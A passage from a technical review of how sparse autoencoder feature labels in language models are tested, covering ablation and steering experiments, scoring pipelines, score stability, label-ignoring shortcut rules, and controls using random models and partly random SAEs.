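| Two opposite directions, or several clusters | 0 | 26 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Too spread out to summarise | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern assigned | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Only about 1% of the pointer-like features and 0.2% of the value-like ones had one consistent effect. Another pattern, effects within a few dimensions, appeared in 19% of the value-like features and 1% of the pointer-like ones. For example, removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in the next.

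The exact shares depend on FEGA's cutoffs, which Hoang and colleagues describe as reporting thresholds rather than universal constants. More than half of the features matched no pattern, and every feature came from one layer of one model. But a single shared direction was rare in all three SAEs and for both kinds of features, which matters for anyone who averages ablation results.

Suppose a copying feature adds 2 logits to the right answer in each of 100 prompts, and every prompt has a different answer. Averaging the change in each token's logit over all prompts gives at most 0.02 for any token, so the feature seems to do nothing. The average is 2 logits if the tester measures the change in each prompt's own right answer instead. Computing KL divergence for each prompt before averaging also avoids this problem, because KL divergence is never negative and so effects in different directions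 cannot cancel.

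## Steering: what happens when the feature is pushed up

Steering raises a feature's activation, often far above any value it reaches on its own, to test what the feature can make the model do. A feature can pass this test and fail ablation, which tests whether the model depends on the feature on ordinary text, or the reverse.

Suppose a feature for questions and a feature for poetry both normally fire with strength 5. The later layers' response to the question feature stops increasing at strength 5, while they respond to the poetry feature only above strength 20.

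| | Response at 0 (ablated) | Response at 5 (normal) | Response at 50 (steered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question feature | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Poetry feature | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Only ablation shows that the model uses the question feature. Steering makes the poetry feature look important, although that feature has no effect on ordinary text.

### The formula and the choice of strength

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation vector:

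x → x + α·dᵢ,

where α is the strength. A close variant, called clamping, sets the feature's activation to a chosen value v and leaves everything else alone, including the reconstruction error:

x → x + (v − fᵢ(x))dᵢ.

Clamping to v = 0 is ablation, so the two tests are the same operation at different values.

Researchers measure steering strength in different units. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp features to values between 100 and 575. *Many Are My Names* uses multiples of the feature's own peak activation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use multiples of the highest activation that any feature has on the prompt. If a feature peaks at 30 and the strongest feature on the prompt fires at 200, a "steering factor" of 2 adds 60 in *Many Are My Names* and 400 in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Results are easiest to compare if a report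 gives the strength as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text.

Arad and colleagues also pass the steered reconstruction to later layers without adding back the reconstruction error. Comparing the result with the model's normal run therefore mixes the effect of steering with the effect of losing that error, the same problem that spoils ablation results. Under strong steering, though, the lost error probably accounts for little of the change.

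Weak steering often does nothing, and very strong steering makes the model repeat one word. The useful range differs between features, so a tester should tune the strength for each one. The final score must use different prompts from those used for tuning, because the best of many strengths will look good partly by luck. In one experiment, Arad and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions per concept and scored the best one on five other instructions.

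### Does the label fit the steered text better?

To score a steering result, one needs a measure of whether the new text matches the label. The intervention scoring of Paulo and colleagues uses a second language model for this. Let z be the label and p the scorer's probabilities. The score is

S = average over prompts of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)].

If the scorer gives the label a probability of 0.1% after the normal text and 2% after the steered text, that prompt contributes log 20, or about 3. The procedure has four steps:

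1. Collect 40 passages on which the feature fires, from weak to strong, and cut each one off after the first token where it does.
2. On ten of them, steer the feature at the last token and show an explainer which next tokens gained the most probability. The explainer writes a label for the effect.
3. On the other 30, let the model write up to eight more tokens, once with steering and once without.
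4. Have the scorer compute how probable the label is as the end of the sentence "The above passage contains an amplified amount of".

The label in this procedure describes the feature's effect on the output. A tester can put a firing label into the same formula to check whether it also predicts that effect.

Scores are only comparable between interventions of equal strength. Pushing hard enough along any direction makes the model write the same few words whatever the prompt, and a label naming those words will score very well. Paulo and colleagues therefore define strength as the average KL divergence between the model's normal and steered next-token probabilities. For each feature, they searched for the α that brought this divergence within 10% of a target.

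Steering can make activations much more unusual for one feature than for another, even at the same KL divergence. If the model hardly responds to a direction, α has to be very large to reach the target. A feature that needs 50 times its normal maximum can get the same score as one that needs half its normal maximum, so the report should include α as well.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than features from a randomly initialized SAE, especially under stronger steering. They also scored higher with their own labels than with labels shuffled between features, so the score measures something about the individual feature. Scores were higher in later layers and had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores.

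### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to predict which features are good for steering. They listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that align best with the feature's decoder direction, which are the ones it would promote if no later layer intervened. They then computed two scores from this list.

The *input score* compares the list with the text on which the feature fires. Each of 20 to 100 sentences contributes the token with the strongest activation, and the score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

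The *output score* compares the list with what the model predicts under steering. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer the feature with a factor of 10. For the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, they compute

(1 − r/V) · p,

where r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the same quantity without steering. The Gemma 2 vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even at rank 1,000 the first factor is 0.996. In practice, the output score is therefore close to the probability of the most likely listed token.

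They computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

Two features from Gemma 2 2B show the difference, both steered on the prompt "She saw a":

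| | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top listed tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering | A sentence about a teacher | A fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is "a mess" |
| Strong steering | "school" over and over, with an occasional "primary school" | "hair" over and over |

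Arad and colleagues count the "primary" feature as a steering failure, which is right if the goal is to make the model write "primary". But the feature clearly affects the output. Under strong steering, the model continues as if the previous word had been "primary", and "school" is a sensible next word. Ablating the feature in text where "primary" occurs might well make "school" less likely. A low output score therefore shows that the feature doesn't promote the tokens on its own list, but the model may still use it.

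Arad and colleagues found that the few features with high scores on both measures generally promote words that often occur next to their top token. One such feature, in layer 18, had forms of "contact" at the top of its list, and steering it made the model repeatedly write "lenses", which was further down the same list. They suggest that such features may be less suitable for steering despite their high output scores.

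Tests based on one set of words will also miss features whose effect depends on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues found many such features with FEGA. The prompt "In my experience," contains nothing to copy, so a copying feature's output score on that prompt is weak evidence of the feature's role.

Filtering by output score made steering more successful. Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 short openings by up to 20 tokens and counted how many tokens came from the feature's list. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 without a filter and 1.1 to 1.4 among features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because the filter and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. A better test would use a judge who doesn't see the list.

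### What the AxBench scores compare

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides such a judge and uses it to compare SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and other ways of controlling a model's output. Each method must make the model include a given concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. The judge, a language model, gives the answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

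SAE steering did badly. Arad and colleagues then repeated the SAE experiment on the same model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, with and without their filter. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
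|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with output score of at least 0.01, Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE with output score of at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

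Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores of Wu and colleagues. The filter itself raised the score over their own unfiltered run by 86% at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 21% at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). At layer 31, the unfiltered run already scored 2.8 times as high as Wu and colleagues' SAE, so most of the improvement there did not come from selecting features.

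Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores differ because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging may matter too. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over five answers. If one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction (ratings 2, 0 and 2) and another does the reverse (0, 2 and 2), the average of the harmonic means is 0, but the harmonic mean of the averages is 1.2. Averaging the ratings first can never give a lower score, so it could account for some of the gap.

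The comparison with the other methods is also uneven, because the filter removes every concept whose feature has a low output score, while the scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all the concepts. The remaining concepts may be easier for any method.

Jørgensen and Hansen saw a sign of this when they chose their own concepts. They took user-assigned tags such as "baseball" from 11 Stack Exchange forums and looked for SAE features that fired on the posts with each tag. With these simpler labels, SAE steering came close to the published LoRA score on several forums, but prompting also improved and still scored higher.

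Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline also filtered features by output score, but removing that filter made only a modest difference. Features selected because their firing matched a tag were still good at steering towards that tag. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations are of little use for predicting which features steer well. The two studies measure success differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The output score depends on a few specific words appearing as the next token, but a judge can recognise baseball in an answer that uses none of them. Jørgensen and Hansen also required a close match between firing and tag, which may have selected unusually good features.

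AxBench's concept rating is more informative about causal use than its overall score. The overall score is the wrong measure here because it drops when steering makes the model less fluent or distracts it from the instruction, which matters for controlling a model but not for knowing what a feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen use the concept rating to judge whether their labels are correct.

Statistical rankings can miss good steering features as well. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma 2 2B with sets of the 100 features that differed most between, for example, positive and negative texts. They also tried keeping the top 50 and drawing the other 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 random draws steered better than the original top 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting,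 where an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, only some of which rank highly. Adding features whose directions were similar to those already in the set improved most results, though usually by only one or two percentage points.

### Predicting steerability from the decoder

Finding the right strength for every feature takes many runs of the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the right strength from the decoder directions alone. They selected features that fired more often on prompts from a safety benchmark than on neutral text and had some effect on the output. They tested each feature at eight strengths on 100 prompts and found the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points.

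The main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 directions closest to it. A negative correlation in the table means that features in denser neighbourhoods needed less steering. The correlations cover only features that reached the ten-point threshold.

| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | Rank correlation with required strength |
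|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | About 0 |

(The Gemma 2 2B rows are for an SAE with 16,000 features. At layer 24 of that model, the correlation was not significant, and strong steering often produced broken text.)

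These correlations could help someone decide which features to try first, but they can't replace the search for a steering strength, because a regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in strengths. The results cover only one behaviour. The program that counted refusals searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and found only 57.5% of the refusals in a check against an independent judge. Khan and colleagues conclude that the true relationship is probably stronger than the measured one. That would follow if the errors were random, but the program became less accurate as steering got stronger, so the errors could have biased the measurement in either direction.

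Their explanation for the pattern is that steering one feature also pushes the activations along the decoder directions of similar features, which matters when interpreting steering results. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α of one also adds α·c along the other. Raising one of the near-duplicates in the Pythia-160M SAE by 10, for example, pushes the activations by 7.4 along the other's direction, because their similarity is 0.74. In line with this, Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as well aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

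A feature may therefore be easy to steer partly because of its neighbours. One way to check is to steer each close neighbour at the same strength. If they all have the same effect, this is evidence about that region of activation space rather than the one feature.

Khan and colleagues left side effects to later work. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses decoder geometry and activation statistics to predict how stable a feature's steering effect is and how far it spreads to other behaviour.

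### Whether ablation or steering is the better test

*Many Are My Names* argues for steering, partly because redundant features can make a single ablation look harmless. It adds that the model can read the same information at several tokens, each with its own features. If an ablation removes the information at one token, the model can recover it from another.

The main objection, which the study acknowledges, is that steering takes the model outside its normal range. The study steers each feature at twice its peak activation in both directions, a strength chosen to make the effects easy to read, and draws conclusions only from the direction and consistency of the effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that steering may bypass the computation that would normally activate the feature. It treats steering as evidence that a feature is sufficient for a behaviour in some context,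 and ablation as evidence that the feature is necessary under the conditions tested.

Ablation can also produce unusual states. For example, a model reading French text may never naturally have every French feature active except one. But this is usually a much smaller change from normal activations than doubling a feature's highest recorded activation.

A control experiment in *Many Are My Names* shows that a visible steering effect proves little. In the main experiment, a feature passed if a language-model judge saw a consistent effect in at least 10 of the 12 texts in a group, for at least two of six groups. The researchers ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, scaled to the peak activations of real features. Of these random directions, 72% passed in layer 9, 60% in layer 17 and 40% in layer 22.

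But between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across most groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. Some real features made the model fall back into the role of an AI assistant, but none of these random directions did. Steering is therefore better evidence when the tester predicts a specific effect in advance and random directions of the same strength don't produce it.

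Ablation is a more direct test than steering of whether the model uses a feature. A clear ablation effect that exceeds the controls supports the claim of causal use, even if steering doesn't work. If ablation has no effect, steering can help explain why, provided the steering strength stays within the range the feature reaches on its own.

Removing either one of the two redundant French features from the discussion of ablation, or the poetry feature above, changes nothing. But if a tester sets one French feature to its usual strength on a text where neither fires, the model should start to predict French words. Setting the poetry feature to its usual strength of 5 has no effect, because the later layers respond to it only above 20. Testing several strengths, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the feature's normal maximum, shows where the effect begins.

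A steering effect within the feature's normal range doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, as the earlier example with three numbers showed. An effect that appears only at several times the feature's normal maximum is not even evidence that the model uses it on ordinary text.

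## Checking that a score is about the feature and not about the test

In the steering experiment, up to 72% of random directions passed a test meant for real features. Similarly, a label's score can be high, or change from one run to the next, for reasons unrelated to the feature. A tester can check for this by repeating the measurement, comparing the scorer with rules that ignore the label, and running the same test on a model with random weights and on an SAE with random parts.

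### Repeating the measurement

Van der Ben and colleagues studied how much scores depend on the details of the test. They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores for up to 267 features per run in SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one detail at a time, using four corpora, five random draws of example passages, two explainers and three rewordings of each label.

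They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is B / (B + W), where B is the variance between features and W is the variance of a single feature's score when the test changes. If the features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and repeating the test moves each score by about 0.1, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. An estimate can be slightly negative if repeated scores of one feature differ more than scores of different features.

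| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

(The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.)

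Rewording the label makes little difference to simulation and detection scores. But when the corpus or the draw changed, no score reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5 on either model. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good.

A low ICC across corpora doesn't necessarily mean the score is faulty, since a feature may really behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles. That explanation is less plausible for the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Yet the ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than two random sets would.

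A feature's score should not depend on which passages were randomly drawn to label it. Each draw took ten passages from the 100 on which the feature fired most strongly, and the explainer wrote a new label from them. The ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten from another draw about as little as two random sets of ten would. In a pool of 250 features, two such sets share 0.4 features on average. Anyone who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single draw for further study is therefore picking them more or less at random.

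The tests were small, which is part of the problem. Detection used ten firing and ten silent passages, so changing one verdict moved the score by 0.05. On Pythia-160M, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so the test could hardly have ranked features with such similar scores reliably. Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing and 100 silent passages, which should give a more reliable ranking.

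Averaging over several draws also helps. If one draw has reliability ICC, the average of m draws has reliability

m · ICC / (1 + (m − 1) · ICC).

To reach 0.75 for detection, a tester would need about 14 draws on Pythia-160M and about 40 on Apertus-8B.

On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over 239 features was 0.52 in one draw of passages and −0.12 in another. If the passages had been chosen independently at random for each feature, these averages should have agreed to within about 0.05, so something must have shifted the scores of many features together, such as a random seed that picked the same ranks for every feature. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, removing this shift would raise the ICC from −0.02 to about 0.1, which is still poor. The very low values for simulation may therefore be partly specific to this pipeline.

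Scoring needs to be repeated even when the labels barely change. For one feature, all five draws produced nearly identical labels (average cosine similarity 0.96), but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

These results matter most for papers that compare SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three architectures and estimated how much of the variance, excluding differences between features, came from each source. Architecture accounted for 0–3% in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 11% or 15% (the paper gives both figures) in the eighth, detection on Apertus-8B. The rest came from the corpus, draw, explainer and wording. The largest gap on Pythia-160M was between a Matryoshka and a standard SAE, which differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but only 0.01 on fuzzing. If a paper reports that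 one SAE beats another on one corpus with one draw, the draw could easily explain the difference.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend checking that scores are stable before interpreting them. The tester repeats the evaluation with several draws and treats the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top-ranked features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. The paper's figures all come from one fixed scorer, so they don't include the variation that a different scorer would add.

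### Rules that ignore the label

Repeating a test can't reveal a flaw that is present every time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such flaws in how evaluation software builds its test passages. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. They came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels. A run typically has 20 firing passages and 5 silent ones.

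The software that marks tokens for the scorer to judge treats the two kinds of passage differently:

- In a firing passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum.
- In a silent passage there is nothing to mark, so it picks n tokens by a pseudo-random procedure. It sets n to the average number of active tokens in the firing passages, rounded up.

Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so n is usually larger than the number of marks in a firing passage. Silent passages had 3.6 marks on average, and firing passages had 1.9. In one run, every silent passage had two marks and every firing passage had one, so counting the marks was enough to get all 25 answers right without reading the label or the text.

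Neuronpedia cuts these passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which gives a second clue: the ninth token is nearly always marked in a firing passage and rarely in a silent one.

| Scorer or rule | What it uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scorers | The label and the marked text | 0.838 |
| Count rule | The number of marks, and n | 0.969 |
| Count rule without n | The numbers of marks in the run | 0.905 |
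| Centre rule | Whether the ninth token is marked | 0.979 |

The count rule has an unfair advantage because it uses n, which the software computes from the true activations. The version without n predicts that a passage fires if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. Chen found this rule after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the comparison was inconclusive. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so all these figures rely on marks that Chen rebuilt. The rebuilt marks seem sound, since rerunning the scoring code also reproduced the stored order of the passages in every run.

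EleutherAI's current software has the same problem as Neuronpedia's pipeline. It always marks the same position in a passage where the feature doesn't fire. Chen rebuilt test passages using the software's procedure, and a rule based only on the marked position scored 0.978.

### Whether the scorers used the clues

A clue in the data does not prove that the language models took advantage of it. Chen checked this by giving each silent passage the marks of a firing passage. More generally, let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of marks in firing and silent passages, and let TV be the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Any rule based only on the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most

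½ · (1 + TV).

Matching the marks makes TV zero, so every such rule can only guess. The count and centre rules fell to 0.499 and 0.494. But the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, fell by only 0.001 from 0.861, so that model had evidently not been counting marks. The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied slightly on whether the centre token was marked. It accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when that token was unmarked, although those passages may also have been harder to judge. Google has retired that model, so Chen couldn't repeat the test on it with matched marks.

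To check whether a scorer uses the label, testers usually run a shuffled-label control, in which they swap labels between features and score the same passages again. A scorer that relies on marks or positions will do as well as before, while one that relies on the label should fall to chance.

Chen ran this control on new passages, cut from ordinary web text at random positions so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in the passage. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score over 49 features was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models clearly used the labels.

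Comparing a feature's label with a shuffled one is an easy test, because the shuffled label usually comes from an unrelated feature, so even a vague label will score higher. Swapping labels between features that fire on similar texts would be a harder test.

Chen proposes two conditions that must hold before a score counts as evidence about a label. The score must beat that of the best rule that ignores the label, and it must no longer do so when the label is shuffled. The first condition is hard to meet in simulation, where test sets mix strongly activating passages with random ones. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI's researchers had labeled, a predictor given only each passage's average activation scored 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Because a simulation score can come largely from recognizing the right kind of passage, Chen recommends separately reporting how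 well the simulation ranks tokens within a passage. Within-passage ranking accounted for 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 on the new passages.

These results don't show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. For two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with a published gap of 0.03 in fuzzing scores, matching the marks changed the gap by 0.004. This is weak reassurance, because in Chen's rerun the gap was reversed and its uncertainty range included zero, so there was no clear ranking for the marks to change. The sensitivity of the planned test for harm to rankings is also unknown. The results do undermine the *level* of a score, since a fuzzing score of 0.84 sounds good but is lower than the 0.97 that counting marks gives.

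### SAEs trained on random models

A score can also be correct about the feature and still say nothing about what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models that had never learned anything. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

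- the normal trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word looks different each time

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features sampled from it. In Pythia-6.9B, fuzzing scores for the random models overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider at the smallest model sizes. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

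A random model has features with accurate labels because the text itself has structure. The word "river" produces the same input vector wherever it occurs, and random weights turn that vector into another consistent vector. An SAE can find that second vector's direction, and the label "the word 'river'" will predict perfectly when the feature fires. The control removes this consistency.

The argument extends to superposition. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a mostly zero vector listing which concepts are present, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This is still a combination of a few directions, now the columns of WD, and an SAE may be able to recover them. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that a random network with a nonlinear step can make its input look even sparser. They leave open which of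 these effects explains the results for language models.

On this reading, the SAE may accurately capture simple structure in the input that a random network preserves. The label can correctly describe when the feature fires, but that is not evidence of anything the model learned in training.

A second measurement did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues computed how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

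H = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation, in its strongest passages, that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "river" has an H of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an H of 3. In the trained model, H rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models it stayed lower, because their features mostly fired on one or a few tokens. H is only useful alongside a label score, since the meaningless control had a high H throughout.

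A random model is therefore the right comparison for testing a claim that an SAE has found concepts the model *learned*, but it isn't needed if the goal is only to detect a topic in text, such as rivers.

### SAEs with random parts

Instead of randomising the model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on real language models, together with three restricted versions:

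- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay random, while the decoder and the firing thresholds learn.

If a test measures whether training found meaningful features, the ordinary SAE should clearly beat all three. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Concept recognition is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a concept, and guessing would score 0.5.

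| SAE | Variance reconstructed | Concept recognition | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average label score, a form of detection score, was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both figures). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, though they stress that they are criticizing the tests, not rejecting SAEs.

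The close match in label scores is not very surprising, because firing depends on the encoder and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is fully trained. The version with frozen, random encoder vectors did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That version is therefore the more relevant control for tests of firing. The label scores also come from a single run, and the test was easy because its silent passages were chosen at random.

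"Soft-frozen" directions are also less random than the name suggests. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore bring a soft-frozen direction to a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction. That is about 30 times the similarity of 0.02 that two random directions typically have in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given direction, but a lower similarity may be enough for a good score. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the perpendicular component to at most 0.31, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

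### What a causal editing score can certify

Causal editing tests whether changing features can change one fact without changing others. The tester takes the features active on "Paris", replaces some of their values with those on "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now outputs Japan as Paris's country but still outputs French as its language. A training procedure selects which features to replace. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

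An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, so it scores about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs for Llama 3 8B reconstructed none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. In layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 because none of them edits well. In layer 12, the fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above an edit that does nothing, the frozen encoder 0.14 above, and the frozen decoder only about 0.05 above. The match of 0.73 to 0.72 holds only for the soft-frozen version. Across all the models and versions with repeated runs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons.

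Still, random parts scored higher than they should have if the score measured only learned features. This happened because the test edits many features at once. Suppose a model stores a city's country in one number and its language in another, and its state is (3, 1). An SAE has features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which fire with strengths 2 and 1, since 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (3, 1). Neither feature corresponds to the country or the language, but raising both strengths by 1 changes the state to (5, 1), which edits the country perfectly and leaves the language alone. So a good editing score shows that the features *together* can express the change, but not that the model uses any one of them as a unit.

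An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the directions that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and a Top-k SAE recovered 43%.

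Ablating a single feature is more informative. In the example with two numbers, removing the (1, 1) feature would change both the country and the language, which suggests the feature is not the model's unit for either.

### What a report of scores should state

The checklist of van der Ben and colleagues asks for the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. With the other controls included, a report should state:

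- the corpus, the number of firing and silent passages per feature, and how the tester chose and cut them
- the explainer and the scorer, with their versions
- the number of independent draws, with the ICC or the overlap between the top-ranked features
- the score of the best rule that ignores the label, on the same passages
- the score with shuffled labels
- for claims about what the model learned, the score of an SAE trained on a randomised model
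- for claims that training the SAE found meaningful features, the scores of versions with a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder
- for interventions, the score of doing nothing and the results for matched control features

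## How far the scores disagree on real features

Researchers compared tests of firing with tests of causal use before SAEs became popular. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked GPT-4's explanations of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen at random from those whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. These were among the best-explained neurons in the model.

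The researchers first tested the explanations by observing when the neurons fired. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the explanation. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" missed days that did not follow the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on".

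The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores, although both measure how well an explanation predicts firing. This is weak evidence that the two scores disagree, because all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1 and so varied little.

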